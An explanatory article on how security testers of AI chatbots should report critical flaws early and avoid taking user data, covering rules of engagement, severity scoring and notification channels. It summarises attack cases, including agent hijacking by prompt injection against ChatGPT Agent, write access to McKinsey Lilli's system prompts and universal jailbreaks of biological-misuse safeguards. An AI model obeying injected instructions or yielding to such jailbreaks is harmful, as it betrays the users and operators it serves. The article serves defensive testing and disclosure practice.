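# Urgent disclosure and the handling of test data in security testing of AI systems

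## How a security test of an AI system is arranged and reported

A security test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's consent. The tester looks for weaknesses much as a criminal would, stays within limits agreed in writing, and then reports to the owner what to fix. Companies have bought such tests for their networks and websites for decades, and they now buy them for chatbots and other systems built on large language models, where the work is often called red teaming.

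Suppose a company hires a tester to attack its customer chatbot for ten days. On the third day, the tester changes the conversation number in a request to the server, and the server returns another user's conversation. Any user could do the same. The tester writes the report after the ten days end. Volkis' *Penetration testing engagement guide*, the public handbook of an Australian testing firm, allows a day or two for writing a report and a few more days for checking it. On that schedule, the company would first read about the flaw about two weeks after the tester found it.

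Two rules apply in this situation. First, the tester immediately tells a contact whom the tester and the owner agreed on beforehand, because a critical finding like this is too serious to wait for the report. Second, the tester does not copy the data. Seeing part of one conversation that should have been inaccessible is enough to show that the flaw is real, and downloading thousands more as evidence would turn a possible leak into an actual one. Security people call such copying exfiltration, whether a thief or a tester does it.

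The case is invented, but there are similar real ones. *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a chatbot whose server would show a private conversation to anyone who supplied the conversation's ID, with no login.

### Who takes part and what they agree

An engagement is one test with an agreed scope, start, end and set of rules. It involves at least an owner, who runs the system and gives permission for the test, and a tester, which can be a team on the owner's staff or an outside firm. The usual reference is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008. It predates today's chatbots, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) still refers readers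 to it for conventional security testing. According to NIST, outside testers bring an independent view, but giving them access to a system is itself a risk. They should therefore sign any nondisclosure agreement the owner requires, protect whatever they collect, and eventually delete it.

Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, distinguishes overt tests from covert ones, which the owner's senior management permits without telling the IT staff. A covert tester therefore cannot reasonably report an urgent finding to the help desk.

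The guides differ on who pays if a test breaks something. NIST suggests that outside testers take on some of the risk and may be liable for damage. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the preparation chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), reflects the experience of working testers and has the customer waive any claim against the tester for crashes. This waiver is part of a "permission to test" document, which the customer should sign before any testing begins.

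An owner can permit testing only of what it controls. If the chatbot runs on rented cloud servers, the cloud company must also agree, and PTES calls for a direct security contact there in case a flaw exposes the cloud company's other customers. Many companies also rent the language model from its developer. The tester must then follow the developer's terms of use, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, and can usually examine the model only from the outside. The people whose conversations the chatbot stores are not party to any of these agreements.

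Under PTES, scope means what the tester may attack, and the rules of engagement mean how. NIST does not keep the two so far apart. Its template for rules of engagement has a place for the list of targets, and the special purpose of the rules is to authorise things that the owner's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. The template also covers:

- systems that the tester must leave alone (the "exclude list")
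- hours, places and equipment
- whether the tester may create or change files, and what happens to those files afterwards
- when to stop, for example on finding traces of a real intruder
- how to gather, store, send and destroy test data, meaning everything the test collects or creates
- what the tester reports, and how often

Both sides sign the last page, so the tester has accepted the two rules from the chatbot case as terms before the test begins, provided the template is filled in properly.

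The parties also choose whether to test the live system or a copy. NIST recommends considering a copy filled with false personal details wherever a test could expose real ones, which is the surest way to avoid taking user data. But copies seldom match the original exactly, so the tester may miss flaws that exist only in the live system. Some AI systems, however, learn from what users type. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that attack prompts can degrade a live system of this kind, so the parties should discuss in advance how far they could restore it.

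A third choice is how much the tester knows at the start. A black-box tester knows nothing about the system's internals, a white-box tester has full details and a grey-box tester has some. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards, treats black-box tests as having little value for its purposes because they can take more time and money. But white-box testing of an AI model can give the tester access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so there is more material that the tester could lose.

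### From planning to retest

In a penetration test, the tester tries to break into the system. NIST divides such a test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties set goals and rules before any testing begins. During discovery, the tester gathers information about the system and compares it with known weaknesses. During the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit the suspected weaknesses. A successful attack confirms the weakness and often reveals more of the system, in which case the tester returns to discovery.

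Reporting is the fourth phase, but it runs alongside the other three. The tester keeps logs and reports to the owner at intervals, then writes a final report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and advises on fixing it. PTES recommends a short daily meeting on plans, progress and problems. Volkis makes contact every couple of days by default, telephones when it finds a high-risk flaw, and telephones again to summarize the results before writing the report. The owner therefore often has a rough idea of the ordinary findings before the final report sets out their severity, cause and remedy in full.

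A serious flaw can also delay the test. PTES advises testers to add 20 per cent to their estimate of the time needed, partly because a significant flaw can lead to meetings with several levels of management. A ten-day engagement planned this way allows for a little over eight days of expected testing.

In NIST's sequence, after the report is delivered, the owner tries the fix on a test system, gets it approved, applies and verifies it, and records what remains to be done. A retest can verify the fix only if the testers repeat the original test exactly. This is difficult with a language model, which may produce different responses to the same prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants the tester to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times to try it.

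The same guide divides the process into fifteen steps, from the decision to form a team to the follow-up after repairs. The fifth step, which comes before any attack, is to confirm how an urgent and critical flaw will be reported to the people concerned. In the tenth step, after the attacks are over, the tester asks the owner to close the temporary accounts and restore any defences it had relaxed.

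### What an AI system adds

The flaw on day three was a server's failure to check who was asking, and it had nothing to do with the model. Because an AI system is still an information system, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from an open security project, recommends combining attacks on the model with ordinary application testing. It also recommends deciding in advance which layers the test will cover and listing any untested threats in the report.

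AI systems differ from other systems in how many places hold sensitive information. The most obvious are conversation logs, which can contain material more private than anything in most company databases. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including requests for help with suicide notes.

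The weights are sensitive in another way, because anyone who copies them can run the model and the owner cannot recall the copy. Training data may include personal or confidential records, and the Japan AI Safety Institute describes attacks that recover some of this data by analysing the model's answers. The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the owner places before the user's input, is also sensitive. An attacker who obtains it can write better prompt injections, which are texts that make the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of the owner's.

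Many chatbots also search a store of documents before they answer. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of an internal assistant that draws on an organisation's confidential database and reveals information about one member to another. Some chatbots also have a memory that carries notes from one conversation into the next, so text a tester plants may still affect answers after the test has ended.

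When a model can use tools, an attack can affect more than the text it produces. If the system runs commands that the model writes, an attacker who controls the model's output may control the machine. Even if it doesn't run commands, one weak chatbot can endanger other chatbots. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a flaw in a Google service on which other companies build chatbots. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found that someone who had compromised one chatbot could silently monitor its conversations, impersonate it and, in some cases, interfere with other chatbots in the same cloud project.

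It is harder to say when a tester has taken data from an AI system. In an ordinary security test, exfiltration usually means copying files or database records, and a careful tester can avoid doing so. But a tester who gets a chatbot to output a customer's address already has the address in the transcript, even if no one meant to collect it.

### Four settings for the same work

Most of the guidance above assumes a contracted test, in which the owner hires or assigns the tester and a signed document specifies whom to call and what to leave alone.

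Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. Here too the parties can settle terms in advance. But the institute works for a government, not the developer, so the agreement has to cover what the institute may pass on to other officials or to the public.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company publishes a policy that serves as the rules of engagement, often with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the policy. Testing has no end date or final report. Testers report each finding separately, so the question of holding one back hardly arises. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed a user's private conversations if the user opened a malicious shared link. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT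 міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, OpenAI raised its severity to critical on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October, and the reward was $5,000. The researchers had tested only on their own accounts.

Meta took longer to fix a comparable flaw, which let Meta AI users see other people's prompts and answers. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* dates the report to 26 December 2024 and the fix to 24 January 2025. Sandeep Hodkasia, who found the flaw, received $10,000, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025).

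Researchers are least protected when they work without a contract. They may have no permission and no safe harbour, and nobody at the company is expecting their report. The accepted practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first tells the owner privately and the two agree on when others may know. This depends on the owner answering. requilence (2025) sent OpenAI an encrypted report on 29 May 2025 about a flaw that showed users replies meant for others, and 48 days later had received only an automated acknowledgement. OpenAI responded after that.

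### Why ordinary findings wait

Early warning is valuable, but testers have decent reasons not to report every finding as soon as it appears. The most obvious is that many apparent findings are wrong, because automated tools produce many false positives. NIST cautions that a second tool often makes the same mistakes as the first, and that checking by hand is more accurate but slow.

When a chatbot produces what looks like another customer's medical history, it may have leaked a real record or made one up. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) calls this the "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem". Uzonyi had reported a leak to OpenAI's bounty programme, which accepted it as real and paid $2,000 only after reopening the submission. requilence argued that the stray replies were genuine because they were coherent, came in several languages and sometimes referred to the original question. This evidence is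 suggestive, but a model can also invent coherent text in several languages.

Severity also depends on context that the tester may lack in the first days. Volkis gives the example of administrator rights over a network that contains no machines or data, which sound alarming but matter very little. Conversely, a leaked system prompt that seems harmless at first may turn out days later to be the first step towards a tool with too many privileges. NIST explains that most penetration tests look for such combinations of flaws. Several findings may also share one cause, such as a failure to install updates, which an owner who fixes each finding as it arrives can miss. NIST observes that administrators often want to fix each weakness on the spot and have it retested at once, and tells testers to steer them back to the organisation's normal change procedure.

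NIST warns that a list of weaknesses in the wrong hands is "a blueprint and roadmap" for attackers. One encrypted report with few readers is easier to guard than forty messages sent over two weeks. Volkis will not report flaws by email unless the client has explicitly accepted the risk, and PTES notes that some organisations prefer to receive certain information only orally.

These reasons are all weak on day three of the chatbot test. The tester can confirm the flaw in minutes with two accounts of their own, and the conversations come straight from the server, so they cannot be hallucinated. The flaw can do harm without a second weakness. A telephone call creates no document that could be stolen, and the tester can still include the root cause in the report.

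## Which findings cannot wait for the report

Testing firms usually use a short rule to decide which findings to report immediately. Software Secured tells clients on its page *During the active pentest* that it may contact them during a test about critical flaws that represent an imminent danger, and that it leaves all other flaws for the final report. Severity and imminence both matter, because a catastrophic flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may be able to wait two weeks, and a trivial flaw on a public website certainly can.

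The leak on day three of the chatbot test clearly meets both conditions. But it is not critical on the usual severity scale, so a tester who relied only on that scale would leave it for the report.

### Severity as a number

The scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, set out the current version in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The tester answers eleven questions. Five concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over the internet, whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence, whether it depends on conditions such as lucky timing, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. For the other six, the tester rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can change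 things) and availability, first for the flawed system and then for any other affected systems.

A published calculator turns the answers into a score. To build it, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups by severity. The score therefore reflects an expert ranking, and a score of 8 does not mean twice the likelihood or harm of a score of 4. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high.

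If anyone can open an account, the chatbot leak is easy to exploit in all five respects, and it discloses every stored conversation. The CVSS calculator still gives it 8.7, which is high rather than critical, because an attacker could read the conversations but not change them or crash the server. If the tester counts needing a user account as an obstacle, the score drops to 7.1. Under a contract that says "telephone us about critical findings" and uses CVSS to define "critical", the tester could leave this finding for the report. It is safer to list the outcomes that require a call in the rules of engagement, such as access to another customer's data, and to use the score as a supplement.

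The owner can also adjust the score for what attackers are doing. The calculator's default setting is the worst case, in which attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If only the tester knows of the flaw, the accurate setting is "unreported", which lowers the chatbot leak to medium. This adjustment is useful to a company with thousands of known flaws, which should start with the ones under attack. But it is the wrong basis for deciding whether the tester should phone the owner, because the best time to call is before anyone else has found the flaw.

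### Severity as a decision

The main alternative to CVSS, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), gives a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) created it in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. An analyst answers the questions in a decision tree until they reach an instruction.

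The tree that CISA (2022) published for its own use has five inputs:

- whether anyone has exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
- whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the software, or sees all the information on the system
- how essential the software is to the organisations that use it
- how badly a compromise would harm people

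The four possible outcomes run from "track", fixing the flaw at the next ordinary update, to "act", involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. A flaw can reach "act" only if it is being actively exploited. The chatbot leak is easy to exploit automatically, since a script can count through the conversation numbers, but nobody has exploited it yet. It can therefore get no higher than "attend", one step below "act", and only if the analyst rates the harm to people or to essential work as high. SEI's *Enumerating Action Priority* describes much the same result for organisations that run software made by others. These organisations defer or schedule the fix when there is no evidence of exploitation, unless the effect on people would be very high.

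CISA has since moved away from this. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets deadlines of 3 to 60 days for US federal agencies, depending on the flaw, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives an agency three days to fix a flaw if strangers can reach it, its exploitation can be automated, and it gives total control or total disclosure, even if nobody is known to have exploited it. The agency has 14 days if the control or disclosure is only partial.

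The directive covers how fast agencies should repair flaws, not when a tester should alert the company, but a tester can use the same three questions. They are whether a stranger can reach the flaw, whether a script can exploit it, and whether it gives away everything. On day three of the chatbot test, the answer to all three is yes, if "everything" means the stored conversations. The tester can work this out without knowing what attackers are doing.

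### Attacks that work only some of the time

An attack on a language model may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas an exploit for an ordinary software flaw usually works every time or not at all. CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts from the CVSS measure of attack complexity. A flaw that depends on lucky timing gets the same somewhat lower score whether the attacker succeeds half the time or once in ten thousand attempts.

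CISA handles this better. Under its guide, a low chance of total control counts only as partial control, but a chance is "low" only if the attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. The classification therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

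The best-documented example concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on a user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, learned about the product's design through early access and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in this work, in July 2025, the CAISI team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

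According to OpenAI's announcement, CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless because other defences in the product seemed to prevent anyone from exploiting them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but the article draws on the announcement, so the announcement is the better source. After further analysis, CAISI found it could get past these defences by combining the two flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to redirect an agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

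A 50 per cent success rate for an attack is little reassurance, because the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 75 per cent in two tries and 97 per cent in five.

The two flaws CAISI found became urgent only once the team saw how to combine them. A tester therefore has to review the earlier minor findings whenever a new one turns up, which is easy to neglect in the middle of a ten-day test. Testers also have reason to mention minor findings at the regular progress meetings, since the owner may know which of the surrounding defences are weak.

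### Write access to prompts and memory

Someone who can change a chatbot's system prompt can change what it tells every user. Under CVSS, this is a loss of integrity, rated the same as the ability to alter any other important file. The rating is accurate, but the owner can't tell from it what the attacker could do with the chatbot.

The usual example is Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, describes its test of Lilli in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. On 28 February 2026, it had an AI agent attack the chatbot without a login or inside knowledge. Within two hours, CodeWall says, the agent could read and write the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts. On 1 March, CodeWall emailed McKinsey a summary of the impact. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of security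 asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the unprotected entry points. CodeWall published its account a week later.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the flaw existed and that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey also says that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. This need not contradict CodeWall's account, which mentions employees' identifiers and search histories but does not show that the agent opened client files. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) criticises CodeWall for not distinguishing between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied, and for offering no screenshots or other proof of the totals. CodeWall's large totals are best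 read as upper limits.

The dispute hardly affects the urgency. A flaw that lets someone without an account read and write a database scores above 9 on CVSS, whether the database holds 46 million messages or 46 thousand. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts, but points out that an attacker could have done so with a single request, for example to put bad figures into the advice consultants received. Kiledjian is sceptical of much else in the account but takes this risk seriously. On this point, he rejects only CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt would leave no trace in the logs. Whether it would depends on what the owner records.

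Fixing a flaw that gives write access does not undo changes already made through it. If an attacker has altered a system prompt or planted a note in the chatbot's memory, the chatbot will keep following that text after the fix. The tester should therefore tell the owner both how an attacker could get in and what they could have changed, so that the owner can compare the stored prompts with a clean copy.

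### Harm through what a model writes

Microsoft has a severity scheme specifically for AI systems, which it announced in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Microsoft uses it as a guide for sorting incoming reports, and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The main ratings are:

| Flaw | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, with no action by the victim | Critical |
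| The same, if the victim must click something | Important |
| Extracting a confidential model, for example by copying its behaviour through queries | Critical |
| Reconstructing confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Making the model reveal another user's confidential input | Important |
| Inferring whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracting the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

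The scheme fills some of the gaps in CVSS. The top rating for model theft makes sense because the owner cannot recall a stolen copy. I am more cautious about the rating for other users' inputs.

 A tester who can make a chatbot reveal strangers' medical questions should call at once, although the scheme puts this one step below critical.

Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether a report about it is in scope. CVSS is of little help either, because FIRST, which maintains it, counts harm to people only where an attack would predictably cause physical injury. CISA's definition of harm also includes psychological harm if it is widespread and serious enough to require counselling.

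This leaves testers to judge jailbreaks largely for themselves. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse. Most jailbreaks can wait for the report. If a tester gets the customer chatbot to write an insulting poem, the company may be embarrassed, but nobody is in danger during the two weeks before the report.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks answers to a wide range of forbidden requests. Between May and August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute searched for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CyberScoop reports that after government testers found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's system, the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Repairs on that scale take time, which is a good reason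 to start them early.

How urgent a finding is also depends on the test conditions. The UK institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans accounts. OpenAI says that by the end, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. A reasonable rule is that the tester should alert the developer immediately if an ordinary user could repeat the method across many requests and get dangerous help that is not readily available elsewhere. Microsoft uses a similar test of public availability to decide whether content about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is in scope.

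### What a day of delay costs

The case for early notice can be put as a formula. Suppose that outsiders find and exploit a flaw at a constant rate r per day. The chance that nobody does so for t days is e^(−rt), so the chance that somebody does is

1 − e^(−rt)

The table gives this chance for two rates. Both are illustrative, not measured.

| Days until the owner fixes the flaw | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 |
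|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| 22 | 19.7% | 2.2% |

In the chatbot test, 22 days would cover the two weeks until the owner reads the report and eight days for the repair. If the tester calls on day three and the owner switches off the leaking function the next day, the risk at the higher rate falls from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If the repair takes eight days either way, the risk still falls to under 8 per cent. The call lowers the risk only if the owner acts on it. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that the parties consider beforehand whether the owner wants to be told of successful attacks while the test is still running, and whether the owner will act on that information.

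At the lower rate, the call removes only about two percentage points of risk. But if a leak would cost the company $5 million, again an invented figure, fixing the flaw after one day instead of 22 saves about $104,000 on average. The call is therefore worth making even for flaws that outsiders are unlikely to find, provided the harm would be large.

The true rate is hard to observe because some people exploit flaws secretly, but the Lilli case gives a rough clue. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. The chance of a flaw going unexploited for two years is less than one in a thousand at r = 0.01 and about 48 per cent at r = 0.001. McKinsey's investigators found no sign of an earlier intruder in client data, so the lower rate fits this flaw much better. However, one case is weak evidence, and an intruder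 may have left no sign.

The past rate may also understate the future rate. CodeWall's founder said that its agent needed two hours and $20 worth of model use to find what other testers had missed for years. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and benefits from advertising the figure, but McKinsey has confirmed that the flaw was real. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If strangers can run such searches cheaply against any company, r rises for everyone.

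The shortest US federal deadline for fixing a security flaw is now three days. According to Automox, a software vendor, the shortest deadline under the earlier directives was 15 days, for critical flaws on internet-facing systems, and the new directive cites AI as shortening the time attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack. The new deadline may not fully compensate for faster attacks. If AI raised the daily risk r from 0.001 to 0.01, a flaw fixed in three days would carry a 3 per cent risk, up from 1.5 per cent for a flaw fixed in 15 days before.

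### False alarms, interrupted tests and covert exercises

A false alarm wastes somebody's evening, and after several the contact may stop taking the calls seriously. The loss of trust matters more than the wasted time. On the invented figures above, calling about a finding that the tester is only 20 per cent sure of still saves the owner about $21,000 on average, enough to cover many wasted evenings. To keep the contact's trust, testers should make whatever quick check they can before calling and say how sure they are. They do not need to have the full evidence ready. CodeWall's first email to McKinsey contained only a high-level summary, and McKinsey closed the entry points on the day it asked for the details.

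Early repairs can also interrupt the test. Once the owner fixes a vulnerability, the tester may be unable to explore what it gave access to, and the system at the end of the test is no longer the one the parties agreed to examine. The owner can sometimes avoid this by blocking everyone except the tester, or by letting the tester continue on an unrepaired copy. OpenAI and the UK institute made repairs part of the method. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations for later rounds based on earlier results. That collaboration lasted months, but in a ten-day contract, losing two days to an emergency repair takes away a fifth of the test, so the contract should allow for an extension.

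Early notice is harder to reconcile with a covert exercise, which tests whether the owner's security staff would notice an intruder, because a sudden repair may give the exercise away. But the tester can call the manager who authorised the exercise without telling the security staff. The manager may be able to close the hole as part of routine maintenance, or may decide to leave it open a little longer. At r = 0.01, five more days carry a risk of about 5 per cent, and at r = 0.001 about 0.5 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an intruder could reach through the hole, which the manager can judge better than the tester. Even if the repair ends the exercise, the owner has learned that an intruder got in and nobody noticed for three days.

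A tester who finds traces of a real intruder has to stop, which leaves the manager much less choice. In the PCI Security Standards Council's example, the owner then starts its incident response procedures, and the test stays on hold until the owner has dealt with the compromise.

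## The notification channel and what happens when it is used

A tester who finds a critical flaw needs a telephone number that somebody will answer, and the parties have to arrange this before the test. A tester who starts looking for the right person after testing has begun is likely to reach a help desk that doesn't know about the test.

### Setting up the channel

PTES gives detailed instructions for an emergency contact list. It should preferably name every tester, the test team's manager, two technical contacts at the customer and one of the customer's senior managers. If another organisation runs the target system, the list needs two technical contacts there as well. For each person, it gives:

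- name, job and responsibilities
- whether they may discuss the details of the test
- two ways to reach them at any hour
- one secure way to send them large files

A help desk can replace a person on the contact list only if it is open round the clock. Everyone on the list gets a copy of it, because the chatbot's owner may also need to reach the testers quickly, for instance if the test has crashed the chatbot.

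The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes guidance for TIBER-EU, a framework for covert attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the person who runs the test for the bank should have a stand-in available at all times. The ECB expects the person running the test to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on it while the attack is under way, so even a well-chosen contact will often be busy with something else. The *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) tells the testers to appoint a deputy for their manager too, and to give the bank contact details for the whole team.

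A deputy contact needs the authority to take part of the chatbot offline, because without it they can do little more than take a message. PTES has the contact list record who may discuss the test, and the parties should ideally add who may order a shutdown.

Under PTES, encryption is compulsory and the parties should agree on a secure means of communication before testing begins. Encrypted email still leaves the subject line readable. The ECB has everyone refer to the test by a code name, so that a leaked message does not identify the bank. Before testing begins, each side should also send the other a harmless encrypted message, and the main contact's deputy should open one too. If the tester has only the main contact's encryption key, the deputy will not be able to read the tester's messages when the main contact is away.

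The channel must still work if an intruder controls the owner's systems. One of PTES's suggestions, a secure mailbox on the customer's own network, does not meet this requirement. Software Secured talks to clients by email or in a shared Slack channel, which an intruder could read from a hijacked employee account. A call to a mobile number that the parties exchanged beforehand is safer.

If the tested AI assistant can search the contact's mailbox, it may repeat an unencrypted description of the flaw to anyone who asks. If a message quotes a working prompt injection, the assistant may also follow that injection while summarising the mailbox. The tester should therefore describe the finding by telephone and send the attack text only in an encrypted file.

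### The first message

The tester calls first and then writes. The call gets somebody's attention, and the message gives the people doing the repair an exact description and a record of the time. It should cover what an attacker can reach, how sure the tester is, whether testing has stopped and what the owner can do at once. In the chatbot case, with "Heron" as the code name, it might read:

> Subject: Heron, please read now
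>
> This confirms our call at 14:45. Anyone with an ordinary customer account can read other customers' stored conversations by changing the conversation number in a request to the server. We are certain because we repeated it with two accounts of our own. At 14:10 we saw part of one real customer's conversation, number 48213. Our testing tool recorded that response, and we are keeping it encrypted until you tell us what to do with it. We do not know whether anyone else has used the flaw. We have stopped testing conversation history and are continuing with the other tests unless you tell us otherwise. All our requests come from the address in the test plan. You can stop the leak by switching off conversation history until the server checks who owns each conversation. Please keep your server logs, which may show whether anyone else got in. Please confirm by 15:30 that you can read this. Otherwise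 we will phone your head of operations.

The message doesn't include a copy of the conversation, because the owner has the original and can find it by its number. It also omits the total number of conversations at risk, because the tester would have to go through them to count them.

Working passwords do not belong in the message either. PTES's *Post Exploitation*, the chapter on what testers do once inside a system, bars passwords from the final report, even in encrypted form, unless the tester masks them so well that no reader could guess them. Leaving them out matters more in an urgent message, which people forward in a hurry. The tester can name the affected account and ask the owner to change its password. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests agreeing beforehand whether the tester must list all the passwords and sensitive data accessed. If so, the tester can send the list later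 by secure file transfer.

### From the call to the report

If the channel works, day three of the chatbot test and the days after it might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 3, 14:10 | The server returns a stranger's conversation. The tester stops reading and notes the time and the conversation number. |
| 14:25 | The tester gets the same result with two accounts of their own. |
| 14:30 | The tester phones the main contact, gets no answer and leaves a message with only the code name and a number. |
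| 14:45 | The tester phones the deputy, who answers and repeats the finding back. |
| 15:00 | The tester sends the encrypted message. |
| 15:20 | The deputy confirms that the message is readable and agrees that the rest of the test can continue. |
| 16:30 | The company switches off conversation history. Customers can still chat but cannot reopen old conversations. |
| 16:40 | The tester repeats the original request, and the server refuses it. |
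| 17:00 | The company starts searching its logs for earlier uses of the flaw. |
| 19:00 | The search ends without finding any. |
| Day 4 | Developers write a proper ownership check and try it on a copy of the system. |
| Day 8 | The company installs the repair. The tester retests it, and the company restores conversation history. |
| After day 10 | The finding appears in the final report, marked as repaired. |

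The deputy's reply at 15:20 counts as an acknowledgement because a person has read and understood the finding. An automated reply, like the one requilence received from OpenAI, does not count.

NIST wants the rules of engagement to include the owner's chain of command for incidents in a form people can consult quickly. The parties still have to decide how long to wait before trying the next person. For a leak of private conversations, it seems reasonable to wait fifteen minutes before trying the deputy and an hour before trying a senior manager. Under the ECB's framework, the senior manager would be an executive, such as the chief operating or information officer, who already knows about the test and can make a decision confidentially.

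If nobody answers, the testing firm's manager can try whoever signed the contract. Meanwhile the tester should leave the flaw alone, keep calling and log every attempt. The tester has no permission to use the flaw to switch off the leaking function. Warning customers directly would probably break the nondisclosure agreement.

The whole test does not usually have to stop when a tester finds a flaw, but the tester should ask before using the flaw to go deeper. The ECB says, as an example, that testers may need to contact the bank urgently before they advance further towards one of the test's objectives. In the chatbot case, the next step might be to search the exposed conversations for passwords that customers have typed in. That would mean reading many more conversations, even though the leak is already beyond doubt.

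The owner may also have to wait before repairing the flaw. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, sets rules for tests of its own systems in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024). Under these rules, a system's owner who hears of a high-risk flaw agrees not to change the system until the test ends or the testers approve. A later passage is stricter and allows the owner to look at findings during the test but not to repair any of them until it is over.

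A freeze prevents early repairs from interrupting the test. But GSA tests live systems, except for new ones that are not yet in use. In the chatbot case, a strict freeze would leave the leak open for seven more days. If outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of exploiting it each day, that adds a risk of about 7 per cent. It is better for the testers to approve emergency stopgaps in advance, in the rules of engagement. The owner can then close the leak on day three and put the permanent repair through its normal change procedure.

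The retest on day eight should cover more than the original request. If the server failed to check who was asking for a conversation, it may also fail to check who is deleting one or opening a file attached to it. The tester can try all of this with two accounts of their own.

GSA keeps repaired findings in the final report and marks them as repaired. It also keeps false alarms, marked as such with the reason for the reclassification, and numbers each revision of the report. Without the repaired finding, readers would not learn that any customer could read any other customer's conversations until day three. An owner may still prefer to delete it because the flaw no longer exists, particularly if customers or regulators will read the report.

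The entry should include the times of the call, reply, temporary fix and repair. NIST lists slow responses to penetration tests among the root causes that testers should look for. If the contacts took nine hours to answer, the owner needs to fix that delay too, because a real attack may also begin outside office hours.

### What the standards require before the final report

Standards bodies agree more on early notice than on time limits. NIST says senior security staff should hear about critical, high-impact flaws as soon as testers discover them. In its example, a tester who gains administrator rights on a critical system immediately notifies the person named in the plan. NIST does not define "immediately" in hours.

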